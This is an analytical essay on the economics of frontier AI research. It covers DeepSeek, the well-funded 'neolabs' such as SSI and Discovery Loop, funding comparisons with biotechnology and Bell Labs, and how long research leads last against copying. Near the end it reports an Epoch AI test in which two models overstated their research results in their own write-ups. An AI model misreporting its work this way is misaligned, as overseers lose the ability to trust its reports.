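An owner who wanted profits could also have justified much of DeepSeek's research. A model that needs less memory is cheaper to run, and DeepSeek was already making money on its low prices in 2024. Yet other Chinese companies with far more money mostly copied existing designs. Liang said they did so because they lacked confidence and were used to selling applications of other people's inventions. Waiting also made commercial sense, because a better design to copy would probably arrive within months.

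Liang's control over DeepSeek's funding seems to have mattered more than the amount. He could buy chips before he had a convincing use for them, and no investor could make him stop research to build an app. DeepMind's owner, Google, was much richer but could change what its money was for. The weakness of DeepSeek's arrangement is that it depends on Liang's judgement and continued interest. Most of his new investors cannot vote him out, and they cannot sell their stakes until 2031.

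## Research start-ups funded before they have a product

When Liang Wenfeng looked for outside money for DeepSeek in 2023, venture capitalists wanted products quickly. A year later, investors in the United States were giving far larger sums to researchers who promised no product for years. Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 and had raised $1 billion by September. In April 2025, investors valued it at $32 billion.

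Other researchers soon raised money for neolabs in the same way. Estimates of how many exist vary widely. The Economist counts 29, with $23 billion between them. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs several of them, counts more than 40, with $40 billion. Leonis Capital, another investment firm, counts 119 that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis includes companies working on robotics and on AI for science, which probably explains part of the difference.

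### Why they appeared from 2024

Before SSI, frontier model development looked closed to newcomers. According to Radical Ventures, the cost seemed too high for a start-up, a few companies employed most of the best researchers, and the big cloud providers had each chosen a laboratory to support. But OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that a new research team could reach the frontier and earn billions, and investors wanted to find the next such team.

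Leonis adds an economic reason. Venture capitalists had mostly avoided difficult new technology in the 2010s because a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars over several years before learning whether its main idea worked, and would then still have to build factories and satisfy regulators. Software was cheaper to test and quicker to sell. An AI laboratory has the same research risk as a company developing difficult new technology, but if it discovers a better way to train models, it can sell the result within months.

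Many researchers were also ready to leave the big AI companies. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, a Wall Street Journal report from January 2026, says that many leading researchers think language models will never match human intelligence, though the big companies disagree. As those companies concentrated on language models, researchers with other ideas had less reason to stay. More than 40 neolab founders have come from DeepMind alone, according to Radical Ventures.

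Investors also funded founders who were not famous. Ben Spector, a 25-year-old doctoral student at Stanford, had no product in mind when he sought money for Flapping Airplanes, which is looking for new ways to train models. The company raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

### Sutskever's case for an "age of research"

Sutskever bases his prediction that research would take over from scaling on a fault he sees in language models. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, he said that they are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to something new. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever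 said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than models do, which a machine might be able to use too. He accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement. But our distant ancestors did not write programs or do algebra, and people still learn these skills from far fewer examples than a model needs.

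People may learn efficiently partly because they can sense how well they are doing. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, noticing mistakes along the way. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until its final answer is scored. A value function, which estimates partway through whether things are going well, would let it learn sooner. Similarly, chess players who lose a piece know something has gone wrong without finishing the game. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient but thinks poor generalisation has a deeper cause.

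He also doubted that 100 times more compute would transform AI. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models and progress would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing.

The clarified version fits the events of 2026 better than the claim that the age of scaling is ending. One of his examples was a coding model that fixes a bug by bringing back an earlier one, but within a year Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. This means companies can make a great deal of progress without solving the problem he thinks is fundamental. His claim about learning could still be right, because the models may have become good programmers in the same way as the first student.

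### Research compute without customers

Sutskever argues that a company without customers can put a larger share of its compute into research. Suppose a large laboratory has 100 units of compute. It uses 30 to serve users, 50 to train its next models and 20 for experiments, divided equally among ten lines of research, so each line gets 2 units. A start-up with 4 units and no users can put all 4 into one idea, twice what the large laboratory gives each line.

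But the large laboratory can also move all 20 units to one idea as soon as it looks promising, and the start-up can't match that. Patel pointed out that the Transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and asked how SSI would recognise the next Transformer among, say, 50 ideas. Sutskever agreed about the Transformer's history but thought SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that it was right.

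By July 2026 he wanted a much bigger computer. In a joint announcement with Nvidia (2026), he said that SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with what he told Patel, because he had always accepted that building the best system takes more compute than proving an idea. SSI had therefore stayed out of the race for chips for about two years.

Nvidia said it had seen some of SSI's closely guarded research before agreeing to invest. It did not disclose the amount, but CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* cites a source who put it at $5 billion. Nvidia's interest is one of the few outside signs that SSI has found something. But Nvidia makes the chips SSI will use, so it has less to lose from a wrong guess than an investor with nothing to sell SSI. Google is in a similar position. In April 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet,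 Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in SSI in the same week that Google agreed to sell SSI access to its AI chips.

### The plan to release nothing first

Sutskever told Patel that "maybe" SSI would still sell nothing before superintelligence. He then said that over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and early, because even most people who work on AI cannot properly imagine systems far more powerful than the ones they have used. He said this might affect SSI's plans.

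He also described superintelligence as something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would do much of its learning in use, so SSI would need to put it to work at some point, and a single finished release is unlikely. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person, which is a long time to go without revenue.

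SSI has not formally dropped its original plan. The July 2026 announcement still called it a "straight-shot" laboratory, but Globes reported a possible product only a month later.

### Six neolabs compared

Sutskever's company is the most secretive of six well-funded neolabs that aim to build general intelligence or automate research. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Reflection AI's founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, came from DeepMind. So did David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and then founded Ineffable Intelligence. Yann LeCun started AMI Labs after leaving Meta over its focus on language models. Jeff Dean founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues on the day of Google's August 2026 reorganisation.

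Most of the funding totals below come from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Laboratory | Scientific bet | Money raised | Compute | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (June 2024) | Models that generalise as well as people; method secret | about $8 billion by July 2026 | ten times more expected by mid-2027 (announced July 2026) | no product by July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines (February 2025) | Models that users can adapt and work with closely | $2 billion in July 2025; undisclosed sum from Nvidia in March 2026 | at least 1 gigawatt, starting in early 2027 (agreed March 2026) | Tinker (October 2025); Inkling (July 2026) |
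| Reflection AI (March 2024) | Open-weight models and reinforcement learning | about $4.6 billion by August 2026 | rented from SpaceX at $150 million a month from July 2026 | Beam 1.0 (October 2026) |
| Ineffable Intelligence (late 2025) | Systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion by August 2026 | large Nvidia cluster on Google's cloud (announced June 2026) | no product by August 2026 |
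| AMI Labs (late 2025) | World models, which predict what happens next in an environment | $1.03 billion in March 2026 | 0.03 gigawatts forecast for the end of 2028 (forecast made August 2026) | no product by mid-2026 |
| Discovery Loop (August 2026) | AI that runs the whole cycle of research | $1.2 billion in December 2026 | supplied by Google for the first year, from August 2026 | no product by December 2026 |

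SSI's funding total depends on the reported $5 billion from Nvidia. Only $2.13 billion of Reflection's total is firmly documented, and the rest comes from a funding round in spring 2026 that got little publicity.

Thinking Machines has moved furthest towards selling a product. Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025) reports that the company raised $2 billion five months after its launch, before it had a product, in one of the largest first rounds in Silicon Valley's history. Three months later it released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models (training existing models further for a particular purpose).

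Thinking Machines Lab released its first full model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Customers can fine-tune the large open-weight model through Tinker. The company acknowledged in *Inkling* (2026) that other models, both open and closed, were stronger overall. In *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it 41 points on its main index, three more than the previous best American open-weight model. That put it about thirteenth of roughly 100 models.

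Inkling relied largely on methods developed by others. It is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's V3. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi to create some of the early training examples. The company plans to do without outside models next time. This approach is fine for a business, but it is closer to what xAI did than to what Sutskever described.

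Its later models are more experimental. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, is a looped Transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers more than once so that a small network can do more work on each piece of text. It scored only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, but was among the best of the models that use a similar number of parameters at a time. A larger relative, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*. The index had become much harder by then, and the original Inkling scored 12 on the same version.

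Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026. It scored 30 on the index, where fifth place required 54. The company's compute lease with SpaceX costs $1.8 billion a year and runs through 2029, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Backs Reflection in $150M/Month SpaceXAI Deal and Unveils Robotics Safety System*. The $4.6 billion would cover about two and a half years of the lease if Reflection spent it on nothing else. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, but Reflection would then have to find compute elsewhere.

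### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, evaluating the result and learning from it. It is starting with machine learning, where a computer can run the whole experiment, and hopes to move on to other sciences and engineering. Google took a stake and agreed to supply cloud computing for the first year, as Small (2026) reported in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company*.

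On 2 December 2026 Discovery Loop announced that it had closed its $1.2 billion first round, led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. Discovery Loop has begun sharing early results with a few companies.

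The number of loops is a poor measure of progress, because 5,000 small adjustments might achieve less than one good idea. Dean also wrote that each member of his team was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but he published no data to support this, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

For now, Discovery Loop is the first customer for its own research tools. This is a sensible way to test them, since its staff will quickly notice if the tools waste their time. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate AI research, and they have much more compute and many more researchers to test their tools with.

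### The comparison with biotechnology

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to work out what investors in such companies are paying for in a GeekWire article written before Nvidia's July 2026 investment in SSI. He listed twelve AI companies worth more than $1 billion each that had no generally available product. Together they had raised about $30 billion and were worth about $127 billion. Project Prometheus, co-founded by Jeff Bezos, had raised more than half of the $30 billion. Etzioni included Thinking Machines because he counted Tinker as a limited research release.

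He thinks their closest relatives are biotechnology companies, which also do years of science before they earn anything. A drug that has not yet entered human trials has less than a one in ten chance of reaching the market, and developing a drug takes about a decade and $1 billion. Investors can still do well. A Bentley University study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016 found that they created more than $100 billion in value for shareholders, although more than half failed.

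Biotechnology investors release money in stages. A company might get enough for laboratory work, then more for a small safety trial if that work goes well, and more for a large trial if the drug seems to work. When a drug fails, investors lose only what they have paid so far. Etzioni argues that neolab investors instead hand over one large sum on the strength of the founders' records. Leonis finds that strong demand for a neolab's shares can even be a reason to raise their price in the next funding round.

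Etzioni slightly overstates the contrast in SSI's case. SSI's money came in three parts, and Nvidia looked at the research before providing the largest. But in a drug trial, the company and its investors agree in advance which result to measure, and a regulator then examines that result. SSI's outside investors had no comparable public test.

Such a test would also be hard to design without changing the research. If each payment depended on a score, a laboratory would have reason to work on whatever raised the score. Sutskever suspects that researchers at the large companies already do this, taking ideas for training from the public tests on which they want a new model to look good. Staged funding protects investors better, but it could push a research-led laboratory towards opportunistic work.

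Etzioni also calculates that a single winner would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion, because early investors aim for ten times their money and he expects most of the twelve companies to return nothing. A value that high has a precedent, since Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. The tenfold target may also be too strict for the whole group, because investors usually want it from an individual company to make up for others in their portfolio that fail. A threefold return on the group would require a winner worth about $380 billion.

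His examples of failure include Magic Leap, which made augmented-reality headsets and raised $3.5 billion over nine years before its product flopped. Another is the AI start-up Inflection, which raised $1.5 billion. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of its team and licensed its technology.

### Founders who went back

Large companies have also hired people from neolabs without buying the companies. According to Verdict, Meta tried and failed to acquire both SSI and Thinking Machines, then hired SSI co-founder Daniel Gross in June 2025 and Thinking Machines co-founder Andrew Tulloch that October. In January 2026, two more Thinking Machines co-founders, Luke Metz and chief technology officer Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI.

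Patel asked Sutskever why Gross, then SSI's chief executive, would leave if the company were making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that he had rejected Meta's offer while Gross had, in a sense, accepted it, which gave Gross a chance to cash in his stake soon. He added that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

This explanation is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in the neolab model. A researcher with shares in a company that may need 5 to 20 years can earn a great deal by joining a rival now. If investors have paid mainly for the team, they lose part of what they bought whenever someone leaves. SSI is especially exposed because it has only about 50 people.

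Thinking Machines shows that a neolab can survive such losses. It released Inkling six months after Zoph and Metz left, and by then it employed about 200 people. It has also recruited from xAI, a larger rival.

### When the neolabs might reach the frontier

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, first published on 5 August 2026, forecasts when each of the six laboratories would first have a frontier model. A laboratory that releases models qualifies by reaching the top five on a recognised index. A laboratory that releases nothing can qualify if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that it has a model of that standard.

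| Laboratory | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

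FutureSearch gives each laboratory a one in ten chance of reaching the frontier before the start of its range. Where the range ends in "never", it gives the laboratory at least a one in ten chance of never reaching the frontier. The ranges are so wide that the order of the first three laboratories means very little.

The neolabs' limited resources help explain the late dates. FutureSearch estimates that Thinking Machines will have the most compute of any neolab at the end of 2028, at 0.9 gigawatts. SpaceX's AI division already had 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026 and was still falling behind. SSI has shown no results but gets the earliest date, largely because it has the most money and good access to chips. The forecasts therefore rest partly on the assumption that resources decide who reaches the frontier, which Sutskever is trying to disprove.

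### Whether investors are betting against self-improving AI

FutureSearch concludes from these dates that neolab investors must be expecting language models to level off. It reasons that if OpenAI and Anthropic automate AI research, each model will help build a better one, and the companies with the best models and the most compute will pull further ahead. A neolab that reaches today's frontier in 2031 would then be far too late. FutureSearch adds that every past prediction of levelling off has been spectacularly wrong.

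METR's findings about Anthropic already give the first part of this argument some support. FutureSearch also has a stake in the argument, because it helped produce the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and expected superhuman AI in about 2031.

To invest in a neolab, investors need only think that language models might level off. Suppose a neolab costs $5 billion, and an investor thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of ending up worthless and a 10 per cent chance of being worth $100 billion. Its expected value is $10 billion, twice the price. Some neolab investors, including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, have also backed OpenAI or Anthropic, so they will make money if the large laboratories succeed instead.

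Investors might also get their money back if a large company buys a neolab for its staff and ideas. Radical Ventures treats this as the middle case, between reaching the frontier and closing down. But it warns that some such deals leave investors with little, and that the number of likely buyers is shrinking.

FutureSearch's claim is nearly the opposite of the truth for Discovery Loop. Dean is trying to build self-improving AI, so his investors are betting that it will work and that a small team can compete to build it. FutureSearch's argument is much stronger against a neolab that builds ordinary language models with less money than its rivals, because such a company needs either the leading labs to slow down or customers who don't need the best model.

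### Progress that rankings would miss

A neolab with a different method might also succeed without appearing in the rankings. AlphaFold, which led to a Nobel Prize, would have scored nothing on a language-model index. A test made up mostly of writing, coding and answering questions would probably miss an important advance in AMI Labs' world models, as FutureSearch concedes. FutureSearch also says its late date for Ineffable reflects how long a laboratory that rejects language models may take to produce something a ranking can measure.

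This defence does not help Thinking Machines or Reflection much, because they have released language models that Artificial Analysis can compare fairly with other companies' models. The other neolabs should not get unlimited credit for being different either. AMI could show that its system predicts physical events or controls a robot better than existing ones, and Silver's system could solve problems that systems trained on human data cannot.

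Neolabs can also point to OpenAI, which spent seven years without a mass-market product before ChatGPT. Its consumer sales in 2021 gave investors little indication that it would become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Etzioni thinks investors now hope for a repeat of its later growth, from almost no revenue to more than $10 billion in three years.

But outsiders could follow OpenAI's progress during those years from one GPT model to the next, and some were paying to use GPT-3 well before ChatGPT. OpenAI was also much cheaper to support. According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT's release. SSI raised about $8 billion within 26 months of its founding, without showing the public any of its research.

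## Whether original research pays when rivals can copy it

SSI's investors are paying for a discovery that the public has not seen. They will do well only if SSI can keep much of the discovery's value. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece tried to explain why imitators, customers and other companies often earn more from an invention than the firm that made it.

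### Why inventors lose the profits

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the paper, begins with the CAT scanner, which shows cross-sections of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British records and electronics company, which introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was much more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not provide this, but General Electric and Technicare, another medical equipment company, could. They studied EMI's machine, copied its essential features and improved on it. EMI had lost the market lead by 1978, and in 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, the collapse of the scanner business forced the company into a takeover.

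In Teece's account, the outcome depends on three things. The first is how well the inventor can protect the invention. Patents work well for some chemicals but often poorly elsewhere, because competitors can design around them. Secrecy works only if a company can sell the product without revealing how it is made. Coca-Cola's recipe is easy to keep secret, but the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, is almost impossible to protect because anyone who reads a description can use it.

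The second is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. Before it does, companies compete by trying different designs, and the first design is often wrong. Afterwards they compete mainly on price and scale.

That makes the third factor, complementary assets, more important. These are what a firm needs besides an invention to profit from it, such as customers, distribution, chips and data centres. The inventor can rent an asset that many suppliers offer, but if only a few firms own it and the invention is easy to copy, those firms can take most of the profit.

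A method for training AI models is a little like both of Teece's examples. It is as easy to pass on as the simplex algorithm once it is written down, but a laboratory can sell a model's answers without explaining how it trained the model, as OpenAI did with o1.

Google's experience with the Transformer only partly fits the theory. Google had the invention and most of the complementary assets, yet OpenAI, with far fewer of them, was first to turn the invention into a mass-market product. Google's assets still helped it recover, because even a late product could reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI used its lead to acquire an asset it had lacked, a large customer base.

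Teece's second factor, whether an industry has settled on a dominant design, also helps explain the neolabs' strategy. The large companies mostly treat the Transformer as that design. If they are right, a newcomer has to compete on scale with much larger firms. Several neolabs think the design is still unsettled, in which case customers and data centres matter less for now.

### How Bell Labs could afford to share

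Bell Labs, Demis Hassabis's model for DeepMind, avoided much of this problem because its parent company, AT&T, had a monopoly. The physicist and historian Michael Riordan (2010) explains in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that a few pennies of every dollar AT&T's customers paid for long-distance calls went to research and development. Managers could therefore support work that might not make money for decades.

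*What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) reports that Bell's engineers first conceived of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. By the early 1980s, the laboratory had about 25,000 staff and an annual budget of $2 billion, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. Anthropic spent more than that inflation-adjusted amount on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

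Bell's scientists had a lot of freedom, but within a practical field. In 1946 William Shockley asked a new colleague, John Bardeen, why the group's attempts to build a semiconductor amplifier had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the material's surface were blocking the electric field. He and Walter Brattain spent more than a year studying those electrons, and in late 1947 a chance discovery during this work led them to the transistor. The research was fundamental, but AT&T had an obvious use for a better amplifier. It also had the complementary assets, since its subsidiary Western Electric made telephone equipment and AT&T ran the network that used it.

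Other companies used Bell's inventions too. In 1956 AT&T settled a lawsuit in which the government accused it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents without charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on these patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. They found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version of the study (2017), they estimated the increase at 17 per cent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

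This is roughly what Teece's theory predicts. Free patents were useful to a small electronics company that could find its own customers, but much less useful in telephone equipment, where Bell was the main manufacturer and the main buyer. AT&T also lost little when others used its ideas elsewhere, because the government let it keep the telephone monopoly only if it stayed in communications.

After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, managers at Bell Labs faced competitors and found it increasingly hard to justify research that would not pay off within several years. Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* quotes Dick Slusher, who worked at the labs for 41 years. He recalled that for 30 of those years the instruction was "Do good physics". Later, researchers were told to help the company, and finally to find work that outsiders would fund. Bell's head of research replied that about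 20 per cent of the 850 staff were still doing undirected research.

Bell's monopoly was not enough by itself to produce original research, since many telephone companies elsewhere were monopolies too and did not do this kind of work. Gertner points out that nobody forced Bell's managers to spend so much on what John Mayo, a later president of the laboratory, called "the unknown". Mayo told him that people could only speculate about why they did. But competition after 1984 made such research much harder to continue, and the big AI laboratories already have several strong competitors. Google's search profits gave DeepMind something closer to Bell's position until ChatGPT threatened those profits.

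### Companies withdraw from science

Many other American companies reduced their research during the same period. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) reports that research fell from about 30 per cent of business research and development in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. The rest was development, which turns existing knowledge into products.

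In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that new companies that never did much science explained much of the shift, but not all of it. They linked about 450,000 scientific articles to the listed American companies whose employees wrote them between 1980 and 2006. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about a quarter each decade, from roughly 19 articles a year to 14. The fall was steepest in the most influential journals. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

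The economists then looked at prices to find out why. Investors and corporate buyers came to value a company's existing stock of research less, while patents kept their value. If research had become more expensive, that stock should have become more valuable, because replacing it would cost more. Inventors still relied on science as much as before, and on equally recent science. This suggests that research remained useful but that the companies paying for it received less of the benefit. Arora and colleagues could not definitely rule out other explanations, including that firms were doing research and not publishing it.

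Copying by competitors is probably one reason companies limit their research. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied 800,000 corporate publications and the patents that cited them. They found that companies did more research when their own inventions used it and less when their rivals' inventions did. The American Economic Association adds in a summary of the study that a growing share of corporate research was reaching competitors.

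Patent citations probably miss much of what AI laboratories learn from one another, since a laboratory can adopt a training method without patenting anything. The studies also cover many industries where products change more slowly and rewards are smaller. They are good evidence that companies respond to copying, but how strongly an AI company should respond depends on how much it can earn before rivals copy its research.

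### An invented example

The imitation lag is the time a rival takes to match an organisation's advance. The following example and its figures are invented.

A research project costs $300 million and succeeds one time in ten. If it succeeds, the inventor earns $500 million a month until a competitor copies the result. After that, the inventor and the competitor each earn $50 million a month for 36 months. Copying costs $30 million, and the competitor waits to see whether the project works before spending anything.

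With a four-month lag, the inventor earns $2 billion from a success before the copy appears and $1.8 billion afterwards. A one-in-ten chance of $3.8 billion is worth $380 million, which leaves an expected profit of $80 million after the cost of the project. The copier makes $1.77 billion from each success, or an average of $177 million per project the inventor attempts.

| Imitation lag | Inventor's expected profit | Copier's expected profit |
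|---|---|---|
| None | −$120 million | $177 million |
| 4 months | $80 million | $177 million |
| 6 months | $180 million | $177 million |
| 12 months | $480 million | $177 million |

Research and copying are equally profitable at a lag of about six months. Below that, copying is more profitable, although research still makes money as long as the lag is longer than about two and a half months. A company that can afford only one might sensibly choose copying, but this works only if someone else is doing research it can copy.

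With a four-month lag, the inventor does worse than the copier only because it has to pay for nine failures for each success. An inventor whose project works makes $3.5 billion, about twice as much as the copier, so looking only at successful projects would make inventing seem the better strategy. Better judgement about which projects to fund can therefore make up for a short lead. If the chance of success rose from 10 per cent to about 15, the inventor would do as well as the copier at the same lag.

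The example leaves out several things, starting with discounting. Research costs come before revenue, and money that arrives later is worth less. Suppose revenue starts two years after the spending and loses 1 per cent of its value for each month of delay. The inventor's $80 million profit with a four-month lag becomes a loss of about $32 million, while the copier still expects to make about $112 million.

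Copying also takes know-how. In the 1910s the chemical company DuPont repeatedly tried to make artificial silk using British patents. According to a 2019 history by Arora and colleagues, DuPont failed because its staff could not understand the patents well enough to apply them, and it eventually needed a joint venture with a British manufacturer. An AI company without experienced researchers might likewise need several extra months and much more money to make a copy that was expected to cost $30 million. Part of what a laboratory spends on its own research therefore pays for the ability to copy other people's.

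The example has only one copier, who earns as much as the inventor once the copy is out. With five copiers, everyone might earn less. But many customers may stay with the inventor because they know the product or have built their own software around it. A laboratory that is ahead can also use its lead to start on the next advance, which may be worth more than the extra sales.

### How long leads last

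The cases suggest that leads in AI usually last months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 was three to six months behind the best models. Google caught up in coding about six months after admitting that it was behind. Meta took 18 months to rebuild its model-building team and reach joint second place.

These figures measure different things, because R1 matched a particular result whereas Google had to catch competitors that were still improving. They also start from public events, which leaves out OpenAI's long private lead before it released o1. A private lead gives researchers more time to work on the next model, but the company earns nothing from customers until it sells something based on the research.

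Even a lasting lead loses value if customers can soon get the same ability for much less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $43 in four months, $28 in six months and $8 in a year. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

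An inventor with no competitor can keep much of this saving by holding its price steady while its costs fall. Once competitors match the model, they can undercut each other, and most of the saving goes to customers. Falling costs therefore make the months before rivals copy the model more valuable relative to the months after.

Catching up also takes less compute over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that waits a year could match an old result with roughly a sixth of the compute, provided it learns the better methods. The leader can use the same methods to build a more capable model, so a follower that matches last year's model has not necessarily caught up.

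Customers don't always switch when a cheaper model is available. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open-weight models priced 70–90 per cent lower than closed models of equal ability. Yet companies still sell a lot of access to closed models. Some buyers may not trust the benchmarks, and others may not think the saving is worth the trouble of switching. This suggests that an inventor can keep a fair amount of its business after a rival matches its model.

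### How knowledge gets out

Publication is the most obvious way for research to reach rivals. Anyone could read the Transformer paper, and DeepMind now delays some papers partly to keep rivals from benefiting in the same way. But companies also gain from publishing. Arora and colleagues list closer ties with outside scientists, a better reputation and easier recruitment of researchers who want to publish. A laboratory that publishes nothing may protect its current ideas but find it harder to hire people who would develop new ones.

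Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Teece distinguishes knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, which they usually have to demonstrate. An engineer who has trained a frontier model knows which problems to expect and which promising ideas have already failed, and a paper rarely includes all of that. Meta's rebuilt team depended heavily on people with this experience.

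Other companies also used research that Xerox did in the 1970s. Its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed the laser printer, a way of linking office computers, and a personal computer with windows and icons. According to Arora and colleagues, Steve Jobs visited in 1979 and used many of PARC's ideas in Apple's computers. Charles Simonyi, who had developed an easy-to-use word processor at PARC, moved to Microsoft and oversaw its Office programs. Xerox did make large profits from the laser printer, which was close to its copier business. Several of PARC's own ideas had come with researchers it hired from a government-funded laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute.

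AI developers face a risk that Xerox did not, which is that a competitor can train its own model on the answers of a finished one. This is called distillation. The developer of the original model can limit access to it, but has to show its answers to customers.

If a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can study and modify the model directly, though they still may not learn what data it was trained on. A limited release can spread further than the company intended. Meta announced the first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Björkegren recounts that the weights had leaked to the public by 3 March.

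A company that keeps its papers, weights and methods secret can still reveal that something is possible, as OpenAI did with o1. Competitors could then stop spending on some of the alternatives, while OpenAI had already paid for its own failed attempts.

### Whether AI researchers will lengthen leads

A laboratory whose models do much of its research might pull ahead faster than competitors can copy it. The best evidence comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

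Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic thinks competitors could use some of what it has learned.

Epoch AI got less impressive results in a test the previous month. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

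The two findings are compatible. METR measured a company where people and models work together, and much of that work is writing code, running experiments and fixing problems. Epoch tested the part that requires inventing a new method. The test was also hard because it compared the models with a human success, and most human attempts to invent a better training method probably fail too. OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that models can produce original ideas, although checking a proof takes far fewer resources than testing a new way of training a large model.

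Faster research can shorten or lengthen a laboratory's lead, depending on whether its rivals speed up too. Suppose one laboratory is four months of work ahead of another. If AI doubles the speed of both, the second can do that work in two months instead of four, so the lead is shorter. If only the leader speeds up, it does 24 months of work in the next year while its rival does 12, and the gap grows from four months of work to 16.

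Much therefore depends on whether competitors have equally good AI researchers. Epoch's results hint that current models may help copiers more than inventors, since models with knowledge of the method came closer to reproducing it. Those models were also newer, however, which may explain some of the difference. If AI makes it much quicker to implement a known idea but only slightly quicker to find a new one, it will shorten inventors' leads. In the hypothetical example, cutting the lag from six months to three would reduce the inventor's expected profit from $180 million to $30 million.

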